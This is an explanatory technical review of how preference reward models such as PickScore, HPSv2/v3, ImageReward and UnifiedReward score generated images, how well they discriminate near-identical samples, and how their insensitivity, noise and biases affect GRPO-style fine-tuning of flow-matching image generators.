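# How well preference reward models tell similar generated images apart, and what this does to fine-tuning

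## How preference reward models score images and steer fine-tuning

A preference reward model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and an image and returns a score. Developers train it on records of people choosing between images, so that it gives higher scores to the images people tend to pick. Builders of text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX use these scores to keep the highest-scoring of several images generated for a prompt, or to fine-tune the generator so that it produces high-scoring images more often.

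Fine-tuning is the more demanding use of a reward model, because the images that one generator produces for one prompt often look much alike, and the training methods described below depend on the differences between their scores. When those differences reflect quality, training improves the generator; otherwise it shifts the generator toward whatever they do reflect. The outcome therefore depends on the reward model's discrimination, which is how reliably it ranks the better of two images above the worse, given how similar the two are.

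### From choices to a score

Preference reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two images and a record of which image a person chose. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the pairs in *Pick-a-Pic* through a public web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again.

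To turn such choices into a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write it as follows, where $c$ is the prompt, $x_w$ the chosen image, $x_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

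Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability climbs toward 100% as the chosen image pulls ahead. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big)\big]$$

Each training step adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which widens the score gap in favour of the image the person picked. The gradient of the loss with respect to this gap is proportional to $1 - P$, so it is at half its maximum size when the scores are equal and close to zero when the network already ranks the pair correctly with 99% confidence. Kirstain and colleagues write the same loss as a softmax over the two scores. They count a tie as half a vote for each image, so the loss for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal.

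The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it would not change if every image for a given prompt scored half a point higher. The loss therefore doesn't give a single score meaning on its own or make scores for different prompts comparable.

### Five reward models

Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on their own data, which had 583,747 examples in the version they report. The model is built on CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, which is a pair of encoders that map text and images into one shared space. PickScore outputs a single number for how well the image and prompt match in that space.

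HPSv2 has nearly the same design. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CLIP model of the same size on 798,090 choices between 433,760 pairs of images, made by hired annotators instead of users recruited online. Many fine-tuning papers use a later release, HPSv2.1.

ImageReward uses BLIP, another vision-language encoder, in which image and text features interact before the network produces a score. *ImageReward* (2023) reports a training set of 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. Annotators first rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the images. The model outputs one number on its own scale, and this number can exceed 1.

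*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) introduced UnifiedReward, a language model that also accepts images and was trained jointly on image and video tasks. It can return its rating as text. The script *unifiedreward_scorer.py* in the public Pref-Restoration code repository searches the answer for "Final Score" followed by a number from 1 to 5. Version 2.0 rates the match to the prompt, coherence and style separately on that scale, and verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.unified_reward* averages the ratings and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Two images can easily get the same rating when it is written to only one or two decimal places, which almost never happens with the continuous outputs of the CLIP models.

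*HPSv3* (2025) also moved to a much larger backbone. Su and colleagues describe it as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on well over a million preference pairs. Like HPSv2, it returns a single score.

All five models can score an image alone, so their output is a pointwise score even when they were trained on pairs of images. In a pairwise judgement, a network sees two images together and compares them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that pairwise judgements are usually more reliable than pointwise scores for images of similar quality.

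The image pairs used to train reward models differ from the images the models score during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues built their pairs from images by different generators, and Pick-a-Pic mixed several generators at varying settings. In fine-tuning, the images being compared all come from one generator at one point in its training, so they may well be more alike than most of the pairs the reward model learned from.

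### What a gap in the score means

PickScore and HPSv2 both start from a cosine similarity. The text encoder and the image encoder each produce a vector, the code scales both vectors to length one, and their inner product measures how closely their directions match. For a generated image and its prompt, the result is typically a little above 0.2 for PickScore and somewhat higher for HPSv2. Differences between images are much smaller. Given a gap of 0.01, without multiplying it first, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people choose the higher-scoring image only 50.25% of the time.

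Both models therefore multiply the similarity before it enters the loss. Kirstain and colleagues multiply by a learned temperature, and the PickScore code in PaddleNLP's documentation shows the same operation on the normalized vectors. Published scores suggest that PickScore's multiplier is about 100. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports average PickScores from 0.202 to 0.230, while *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 21.72 for an untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 23.41 for a tuned one. The two papers use different generators, but their scores are similar only if the *DanceGRPO* figures are multiplied by roughly 100.

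For HPSv2, a multiplier of 100 in the loss is a sensible assumption rather than a confirmed value. Wu and colleagues multiply the similarity by 100 when they report scores, but the loss uses a learned multiplier, $1/\tau$. CLIP models commonly finish training with $\tau$ near 0.01, which gives a multiplier near 100.

With a multiplier of 100, a raw gap of 0.001 becomes 0.1, and the formula predicts that the higher-scoring image wins 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A raw gap of 0.01 becomes 1, and the predicted win rate rises to 73.1%. A predicted win rate of 90% requires a raw gap of about 0.022. These percentages are the reward model's predictions and need to be checked against people's actual choices.

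Some papers report PickScore in a third form, with values between 0.8 and 0.95. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, give averages of 0.887 to 0.907 for four recent generators, and *$\lambda$-Controlled GRPO* (2026) gives 0.828 and 0.836 for two tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. These values appear to be the larger PickScore figures divided by 26, a number inferred from how the values line up. Dividing by 26 turns the 21.72 from Liu and colleagues into 0.835, and Yu and Lu's range corresponds to 23.1 to 23.6 on the larger scale. The table shows one image in all three forms.

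| Form of PickScore | Same image | Gap that predicts 52.5% | Gap that predicts 73.1% | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine similarity | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Xue and colleagues |
| Multiplied by about 100 | 23 | 0.1 | 1 | Liu and colleagues |
| Multiplied by about 100, divided by about 26 | 0.885 | 0.0038 | 0.038 | Yu and Lu |

Only some papers name the form they use. *Training-Free Hidden-State Refinement for Flow-Matching Image Generators* (2026), for example, specifies the raw cosine similarity. The third form is especially easy to misread because its scores can exceed 1. A raw similarity of 0.27 would already give a score above 1, so a PickScore of 0.89 is not 89% of a maximum.

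### Denoising, with and without added randomness

Most recent image generators use flow matching. Let $x_0$ be a real image and $x_1$ a sample of pure random noise. Training mixes the two in varying proportions,

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and teaches a network $v_\theta$ to predict the direction from image to noise, $x_1 - x_0$, from the mixture, the time $t$ and the prompt. To generate an image, the sampler starts at $t = 1$ with fresh noise and follows the predicted direction backwards to $t = 0$ in a series of denoising steps. The path obeys an ordinary differential equation, $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$, hence the name ODE sampling. Nothing after the starting noise is random. The same noise and the same prompt always produce the same image.

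That is a problem for reinforcement learning, which works by trying variations and then making the successful ones more probable. A deterministic path offers no variations along the way, and it gives no convenient probability for the step the sampler took. The Flow-GRPO method of Liu and colleagues gets around this by replacing the ordinary equation with a stochastic one (an SDE):

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1 - t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw$$

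The last term injects fresh noise, scaled by $\sigma_t$. Liu and colleagues choose $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with a constant $a$, so the injected noise is strongest early, when the picture is still mostly noise, and fades toward the end. The added term in the square brackets compensates for this noise. It contains $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$, the network's current estimate of the pure noise $x_1$, and because $t$ runs downward, it moves the sample away from that estimate. In the continuous-time limit the two effects balance exactly, so at every $t$ the partly denoised images have the same overall distribution as under the ODE. Real samplers take a finite number of steps, so the match is approximate.

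SDE sampling also provides the missing probabilities. Each step draws the next, slightly cleaner sample from a Gaussian distribution. The network sets the mean and $\sigma_t$ sets the width, so the probability of any step is easy to compute.

This lets Liu and colleagues treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. In reinforcement learning terms, the generator is the policy. The state consists of the prompt, the time and the partly denoised image, and the action is the next sample. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where the reward model scores the finished image. To save computing time, they use 10 denoising steps per image during training and return to the usual 40 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium when using the tuned generator.

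Xue and colleagues published DanceGRPO in the same month. It follows the same plan and extends it to older diffusion models and to video. It updates the generator on only a subset of the denoising steps. It also starts all images for one prompt from the same noise, because Xue and colleagues found that separate starting noise made training on video unstable. The images the reward model has to tell apart then differ only because of the noise injected during sampling. Later methods restrict the randomness further. Yu and Lu, for example, use SDE sampling in a short window of early steps and ODE sampling for the remaining steps.

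### The update to the generator

Both methods take their learning rule from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which other researchers had developed for language models. For each prompt the generator draws a group of $G$ images (16 in Yu and Lu's experiments). The reward model scores them, and each image gets an advantage, the weight it will carry in the update:

$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R^i - \mathrm{mean}(R^1, \dots, R^G)}{\mathrm{std}(R^1, \dots, R^G)}$$

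Here $R^i$ is the score of image $i$. A group of four images with PickScores of 22, 23, 23 and 24 has a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the last image more probable and those that led to the first less probable, while the two average images contribute nothing. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, they would be just as large if the four scores were a hundred times closer together, and it hardly matters which of PickScore's three forms is used.

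The advantages enter an objective that training maximizes. Denoising step $t$ of image $i$ contributes

$$J_t^i = \min\big(\rho_t^i \hat{A}^i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}^i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and the objective is the average of these contributions over all steps, all images in the group and all prompts. The ratio $\rho_t^i$ compares how probable step $t$ of image $i$ is under the current generator with how probable it was under the version that drew the image. If the advantage is positive, raising the ratio raises the objective, but only up to $1 + \varepsilon$. Beyond that point the clipped term takes over and there is no further gain. If the advantage is negative, the gain from lowering the ratio stops at $1 - \varepsilon$. Clipping thus keeps a single batch of images from moving the generator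 too far. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight $\beta$, penalizes distance from the original generator $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Liu and colleagues keep this penalty, and Xue and colleagues leave it out by default.

The original method converts the final image's score into one advantage and applies it to every denoising step, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) also notes. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count this among the method's weaknesses, because early steps settle an image's global structure and late steps refine its details. If an image has a good layout but a deformed hand, the steps that set the layout get the same advantage as the steps that formed the hand.

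### Insensitivity, noise and bias

The score approximates how good people would judge an image to be, and fine-tuning optimizes the score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that degrades performance on the true objective. When this happens during fine-tuning, the score keeps rising while image quality stalls or falls.

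Reward models can be flawed in different ways, and these differences affect what training does. Hong and colleagues assembled pairs of images for the same prompt, one clean and one with visible structural errors, and some of their pairs illustrate these flaws well.

A reward model is insensitive when a real difference between images barely changes its score. For the prompt "a wooden table and a fabric hat", HPSv2 gave 0.2878 to the clean image and 0.2893 to the flawed one. With a multiplier of 100, that gap gives the flawed image a 54% chance of being preferred, even though a viewer can tell the two apart. A second model, which judges whether an image matches its prompt, gave both images the maximum score of 1.0.

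Noise is the reverse problem, in which the score changes without a real difference between the images. Suppose a generator draws the same dog on the same lawn twice, and the two pictures differ only in how a few blades of grass fall. No viewer has a reason to prefer either. If their raw PickScores are 0.229 and 0.231, the gap of 0.002 doesn't reflect a difference in quality, but GRPO will still treat the second image as better.

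A reward model is biased when its score consistently moves in the wrong direction. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.2795 and the flawed one 0.2988, which corresponds to a predicted 87% preference for the flawed image. One pair can show the direction of an error, but bias requires the error to recur across many images, like the tendency to favour oversaturated colours that Wang and colleagues attribute to HPSv2.

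When a reward model is insensitive to a flaw, fine-tuning leaves the flaw uncorrected because removing it barely raises the reward. Noise in the scores pushes individual updates in arbitrary directions, but these errors partly cancel over many groups. Bias leads most directly to reward hacking because its errors don't cancel. Errors that look like noise in a few samples can also act as bias during fine-tuning. A CLIP-based reward model always gives the same image the same score, so if a faint texture happens to raise the score, fine-tuning can make that texture increasingly common.

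## Agreement with human choices and with what the image shows

The standard test of a reward model uses pairs of images that people have compared. The model scores both images, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the image people chose gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. No model can reach 100%, because people often disagree about which image is better, so an accuracy figure means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other.

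### How often people agree

*ImageReward* measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two hired annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two researchers did so 71.2% of the time. In a larger test, the ImageReward model matched the human choice in 65.1% of pairs, about as often as one annotator matched another. That test may slightly overstate the model's agreement with people, since its 466 prompts came from annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers.

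Agreement between annotators was higher, averaging 78.1%, in the test set that Wu and colleagues built for HPSv2. Ten annotators ranked each prompt's nine images, which came from nine different generators. They generally agreed less when two generators were similar in quality. They agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor, 1.4.

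Kirstain and colleagues measured how well outsiders can predict the choice of the person who wrote the prompt. Their friends and colleagues scored 68.0%, and PickScore scored 70.5%. The outsiders were at a disadvantage because they didn't know what picture the prompt's writer had in mind. The test had only 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about two points, and PickScore's lead may be due to chance.

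These numbers also depend on how each paper treats ties. Kirstain and colleagues give half a point when only one of the user's label and the prediction is a tie. Under this rule, someone who always answers "tie" scores above 50%, which probably explains why the random baseline in their results is 56.8%. PickScore is therefore about 14 points above the baseline, rather than 20 points above 50%. The annotators for *ImageReward* sorted between four and nine images into five slots, with at most two images in a slot. With nine images, four of the 36 pairs are always tied, however many the annotator finds equally good. Wu and colleagues recorded a choice for every pair. Two of the three datasets therefore contain forced choices between images that the annotator may not have been able to tell apart.

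A model can match individual choices more often than two people agree with each other, because it can learn what most people prefer. Suppose 78% of annotators would choose image A over image B. Two annotators picked at random then agree with probability $0.78^2 + 0.22^2$, or about 66%, but a model that always favours A matches 78% of individual choices. If annotators are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is no higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. For the ImageReward annotators, the ceiling therefore lies between 65% and 78%. Wu and colleagues found that single annotators matched the average ranking 85.0% of the time, and HPSv2's accuracy of 83.3% is close to that.

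### One image, two prompts

People choose an image partly because it fits the prompt and partly because it looks good, and preference accuracy does not separate the two. Su and colleagues isolate fit to the prompt by pairing a single image with one correct and one incorrect description and checking which description scores higher. Because the image is the same in both cases, its beauty or sharpness cannot decide the outcome.

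The pairs come from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground uses descriptions that contain the same things in different arrangements. WhatsUp and CV-Relation test spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another, and CV-Count tests counting. The table compares some of the results with accuracy on human choices from ImageRewardDB, the dataset created for ImageReward. All figures are percentages, and chance is 50%.

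| Model | Human choices | Winoground | WhatsUp | CV-Relation | CV-Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without preference training | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 70.5 |

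The older reward models do no better than chance on spatial relations, but they are much better at detecting whether the image contains what the description mentions. When the wrong description adds an object or attribute that the image lacks, HPSv2 scores the correct one higher 91.9% of the time.

HPSv3 does far better on spatial relations, but worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model it was built from. Su and colleagues scored images with the original Qwen model by asking it whether the picture was a good image of the description and using the probability that it answered "Yes". Preference training improved accuracy at predicting human choices by about ten points, while accuracy on Winoground fell from 83.4% to 66.9%.

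Some of that fall may reflect drift in the general level of scores from prompt to prompt rather than a loss of visual ability. The fixed-image test compares scores for different prompts, which ordinary preference training does not make comparable. A reward model could therefore rank the images for each prompt correctly and still fail the test. Distinguishing drift from lost ability requires a test that compares two images for the same prompt.

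Su and colleagues also tried to preserve the visual ability of a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-2B, during preference training. They trained fewer layers, restricted the size of the weight changes, and averaged the new weights with the old ones. None of these methods both preserved the original ability and matched the preference accuracy of normal training. Directly training the probability of "Yes" preserved most of the ability but lowered preference accuracy by two points.

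### Style as a shortcut

Su and colleagues trace the problem to the training pairs. For the prompt "a red cup to the left of a blue plate", one image might be sharp and show this arrangement, while the other is blurry and has the cup on the right. People choose the sharp, correct image. A network can lower its training loss on this pair by learning about left and right, or equally well by giving sharp images higher scores. If the better match is also the better-looking image in most pairs, the network can lower its loss considerably by scoring appearance alone.

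The argument is easier to see if we split the score into two parts, $r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$. Here $a(x)$ is the average score of image $x$ over many prompts, so it captures general appeal, and $m(x,c)$ is the remainder, which depends on the match with prompt $c$. For an ordinary pair with chosen image $x_w$ and rejected image $x_l$, the score gap is

$$\big[a(x_w) - a(x_l)\big] + \big[m(x_w,c) - m(x_l,c)\big].$$

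Training widens the gap, and it can do this through either bracket. With one image, a correct prompt $c_w$ and a wrong prompt $c_l$, general appeal cancels out and only the match remains:

$$r(x,c_w) - r(x,c_l) = m(x,c_w) - m(x,c_l).$$

General appeal is a legitimate part of a preference score, since people do like sharp images. It becomes a problem when it substitutes for how well the image matches the prompt, especially in comparisons between samples from a single generator. Two such samples usually share much of their style, so they differ little in general appeal, and a reward model that has learned mostly about style has little basis for telling them apart.

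### Training on pairs that share an image

As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose training on pairs with one image and two prompts, which they call CrossPairs. They made these from existing datasets without new annotation. To produce wrong descriptions, they swapped the attributes of two objects, replaced a relation such as "left" with its opposite, or changed a count by one. They mixed 37,444 CrossPairs with 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB and trained a reward model on top of Qwen3-2B. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on only the ordinary pairs.

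Both reward models agreed with human choices 66.3% of the time. On eight fixed-image tests, average accuracy was 78.4% without CrossPairs and 85.3% with them, close to the original Qwen3-2B's 85.4%. On CV-Relation, however, accuracy was lower with CrossPairs (74.5%) than without them (78.9%).

The fixed-image tests have the same format as CrossPairs, which gives the new model an advantage. MJ-Bench is a more independent check, because it has pairs of images generated for the same prompt, with human labels for which image fits better. CrossPairs raised overall accuracy on MJ-Bench from 62.4% to 68.0%, and accuracy on counting from 66.1% to 75.0%. Because both images in a pair share a prompt, drift between prompts cannot explain these gains.

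Su and colleagues then used the reward models to improve generated images and tested the results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images show the right objects, colours, positions and numbers. Their model beat the other reward models by an average of 4.0% in best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ images, and by an average of 5.5% in reinforcement learning. Its lead over the strongest competitor was smaller. With 50 candidates from the fast generator SD-Turbo, selection with CrossPairs gave 64.5% accuracy, against 62.4% for HPSv3. With only four candidates, the lead over the strongest competitor was within sampling noise.

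The reward models trained with and without CrossPairs had identical accuracy on human choices and differed only slightly in best-of-n selection. Su and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against each of them, using DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method, with eight images per prompt. GenEval accuracy rose to 61.5% after 50 iterations with the CrossPairs model, but fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50 with the other.

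This is probably because selection can only pick from images the generator already produces, whereas fine-tuning can keep moving the generator toward images that score higher. Su and colleagues also used only ten denoising steps and turned off classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. The starting images were therefore poor, which left much room for change in either direction.

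### Biases in the image's general appeal

General appeal cancels out in a CrossPair, so this kind of training cannot correct a bias in how a reward model scores looks. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traced one such bias from human choices to reward models and then to generated images.

Forty-seven people ranked sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated. Two faces in each set were real photographs, and the main analysis compared only those two to keep image quality roughly constant. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge fidelity and quality ($p = 0.0018$). The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

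Mannering and colleagues tested reward models on 100 images of faces, editing 40 attributes one at a time, such as age, hair colour and attractiveness. For four of five preference reward models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score. The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore and 0.52 for HPSv3. It was weakest for ImageReward, at 0.30, possibly in part because its annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste.

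Optimizing the score can move images away from what the prompt requests. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and repeatedly adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. Over the same steps, a separate network's estimate of attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, a clear case of reward hacking. Fine-tuning generators with HPSv2.1 or PickScore also made faces more attractive by the same estimate.

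Mannering and colleagues caution that no single experiment isolates attractiveness. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings. The editing tool may also have changed features besides the intended one. Real photographs avoid the editing problem, and on two sets of them the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness was still 0.35.

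The bias is also weaker among unedited images from a single generator. Mannering and colleagues generated portraits with five generators and scored them with four reward models, and the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. The highest accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores. Fine-tuning can still amplify a weak bias because the bias pushes in the same direction at every step.

Two reward models can also agree with people about equally often yet have opposite biases. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of an image. HPSv2 agreed with human raters on 82% of 500 pairs of inpainted images, and PickScore on 80%. Yuan and colleagues then used each reward model to select the best and worst of 16 candidates per prompt, and fine-tuned generators on these pairs. HPSv2 led to brighter, busier and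 more colourful images, and PickScore to dimmer and plainer ones. The size of the difference depended on the generator. On colour, GPT-4 gave the two versions of BrushNet average ratings of 81.3 and 70.6, and the two versions of FLUX.1 Fill 71.0 and 69.8.

The training data account well for HPSv2's bias toward vivid colours, but they don't explain why PickScore would favour muted ones. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each reward model's dataset. In the HPSv2 data, the preferred images scored 4.1 points higher on colour than the rejected ones. In Pick-a-Pic, which was used to train PickScore, the difference was close to zero.

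### Whole-number grades

UnifiedReward illustrates insensitivity. When Su and colleagues used it to rate one image at a time, it could return only whole numbers. Its accuracy on human choices was 60.0%, well below that of HPSv3, but its average on the fixed-image tests was slightly higher, at 77.2% to HPSv3's 76.5%. Su and colleagues suggest that the whole-number ratings may explain its lower accuracy on human choices. Poor visual understanding is an unlikely explanation, given its results on the fixed-image tests.

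Coarse grades make ties unavoidable. If 16 images receive whole-number grades from 1 to 5, at least 18 of the 120 pairs must tie. If all the images get a 3 or a 4, which is plausible for similar samples from one generator, at least 56 pairs tie.

The best-of-n results are direct evidence that such ties hide real differences. Su and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt with FLUX.1-Schnell and repeated the selection 200 times. With all 50 images available, a reward model that gives every image a different score would pick the same one each time. With UnifiedReward, GenEval accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point across repetitions, because several images shared the top grade and some passed the GenEval check while others failed. More decimal places in the rating would break many of these ties, but would help only if the added digits reflected differences in quality.

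### From mixed pairs to near-identical samples

Accuracy figures for reward models usually average over easy and hard pairs. If seven in ten pairs are easy, a model that is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones has an accuracy of 83%. A model that is right on 83% of each kind has the same average, but only this second model would be much use for ranking near-identical samples. We can't tell from the average alone which of the two we have.

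Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on how accuracy changes when the images come from a narrower range. They evaluated several reward models on their own test set, which has images from nine generators and some real photographs, and on the ImageReward test set, which has only Stable Diffusion images.

| Predictor | Nine generators and photographs | Stable Diffusion only |
|---|---|---|
| One person predicting another | 78.1% | 65.3% |
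| ImageReward | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 62.9% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.7% |

Accuracy is lower in every row of the second column. HPSv2 drops by more than 17 points, and its clear lead over ImageReward almost disappears. The two test sets also differ in their prompts, annotators and instructions, so the similarity of the images may account for only part of the drop. ImageReward drops the least, perhaps because its training data came from the same source as the second test set.

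Even the Stable Diffusion pairs may be easier than the comparisons in fine-tuning. In DanceGRPO, for instance, all the images for a prompt start from the same noise. Pick-a-Pic includes pairs that one generator produced at different guidance settings, but PickScore's 70.5% accuracy was measured across all kinds of pairs together.

Accuracy is hard to measure on near-identical images. As two images become more alike, human choices between them approach chance, and so does the measured accuracy of any reward model, however good. An accuracy of 55% could mean that the model misses real differences or that there are hardly any to find. Judgements of the same pair from several people help to separate these explanations. If nine of ten people choose the same image, the difference is probably real, and a reward model that prefers the other image has made an error.

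Another option is to use pairs that differ in something people can check, such as the number of objects. MJ-Bench includes counting pairs like these, and even the reward model trained with CrossPairs gets a quarter of them wrong. For fine-tuning, the most informative test would use pairs from the generator being fine-tuned, sorted by similarity, with several human judgements for each pair. Developers could also train reward models on the close pairs in this data.

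## Score differences from noise at early and late denoising steps

How similar the images in a group look depends on when the sampler adds noise. Early in denoising, when the sample is still mostly noise, a random change can move an object or alter the whole composition. Near the end, it can alter little more than texture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *E-GRPO* that late changes produce images too similar to rank: "reward models struggle to discern subtle trajectory deviations in low-entropy regimes". Entropy here measures how much randomness a denoising step adds. If they are right, the score gaps from late steps are mostly meaningless, but GRPO still scales them up to advantages of normal size.

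### How much noise each step adds

In SDE sampling, the noise injected at each step has a standard deviation of $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. Zhang and colleagues keep Flow-GRPO's schedule, $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, so the entropy of a step is

$$h(t) = \frac{d}{2}\,\log\frac{2\pi e\,a^2\,t\,\Delta t}{1-t},$$

where $d$ is the number of values that make up the sample. The prompt, the image and the reward model don't appear in the formula. A high-entropy step is simply a step with a lot of injected noise.

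With 16 equal steps and $a = 0.7$, the value used in the E-GRPO experiments, the noise injected at $t = 15/16$ has a standard deviation of $0.7 \times \sqrt{15} \times \sqrt{1/16}$, or 0.68. At $t = 2/16$ it is 0.066, about a tenth as much. At $t = 1$ the formula gives infinity, so the sampler needs a finite substitute for the first step.

In practice, flow-matching generators often use unequal steps. A time shift $s$ replaces the evenly spaced time $\hat t$ with

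$$t = \frac{s\,\hat t}{1 + (s-1)\,\hat t}.$$

A shift $s$ above 1 places more of the steps at high noise levels and makes the last steps longer. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) sets $s$ to 3 for FLUX.1-dev. The table gives the standard deviation of the injected noise with and without this shift, again for 16 steps and $a = 0.7$.

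| Steps left | $t$, equal steps | Noise, equal steps | $t$, shift of 3 | Noise, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.678 | 0.98 | 0.723 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.303 | 0.90 | 0.373 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.75 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.50 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.066 | 0.30 | 0.167 |

With the shift, the noise falls by a factor of four between the first and last rows, compared with a factor of ten without it. How much a late step can change therefore depends on both the schedule and the step number.

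### Score variance from noise at one step

Zhang and colleagues sampled images from FLUX.1-dev with noise at a single step and kept all other steps deterministic. Noise at step 2 produced clearly different images with clearly different CLIP scores. Noise at step 6 produced images that looked nearly the same, and their CLIP scores varied about as much as those of a finished image with 10% random noise added. Merging step 6 with the steps after it (described below) made the images and their scores more varied.

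He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, had already found a similar pattern with PickScore, a preference reward model. They generated groups of 24 images for 200 prompts, adding noise at only one step, and measured the standard deviation of the scores within each group. It was highest when they added noise at steps 0 to 2 and close to zero at steps 6 to 8.

The comparison with 10% random noise is useful because it gives a rough idea of how much a score varies when the content of an image stays the same. Suppose a score is the sum of a part $q$ that reflects quality and an independent part $e$ that does not. The correlation between score and quality is then

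$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}}.$$

If $e$ has a variance of 1 and the scores in a group have a total variance of 10, the correlation is 0.95. If the total variance is 1.2, the correlation drops to 0.41, and five sixths of the variance in the advantages comes from $e$ rather than from quality.

Late-step groups may well resemble the second example, but similar variances don't prove it. Random grain in one set of images could make scores vary as much as better or worse hands in another. No human judged the images, so we don't know whether CLIP was insensitive to differences that people would care about or correctly gave similar scores to equally good images.

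CLIP is also a weak stand-in for a preference reward model because it wasn't trained on human choices. And if sampling took 16 steps, as in the training runs, step 6 falls in the first half and isn't a late step. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on that half.

Zhou and colleagues offer more direct evidence that irrelevant detail can affect a preference score. They injected noise at one step, then finished the same partly denoised sample several times, using a different number of deterministic steps each time. The content stayed similar, but textures and small details changed, and HPSv2.1 scored the images inconsistently. The same sample could get a different advantage, or even one with the opposite sign, depending on how many steps were used to finish it.

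Zhou and colleagues' method, Granular-GRPO, finishes every sample three times, using all the remaining steps, every second step and every third step. It computes advantages separately for each version of the group and adds them up, so a sample gets a large positive advantage only if it does well in several versions. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, the method raised the average UnifiedReward rating from 3.688 to 3.783, although UnifiedReward was not used in training.

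### Merging steps and giving each its own group

E-GRPO makes low-noise steps noisier so that the images vary more. Using SDE sampling at several steps in a row would also increase variation, but the final score would then reflect several random changes at once. A helpful change at one step could be followed by a harmful one at the next, and GRPO would penalize both.

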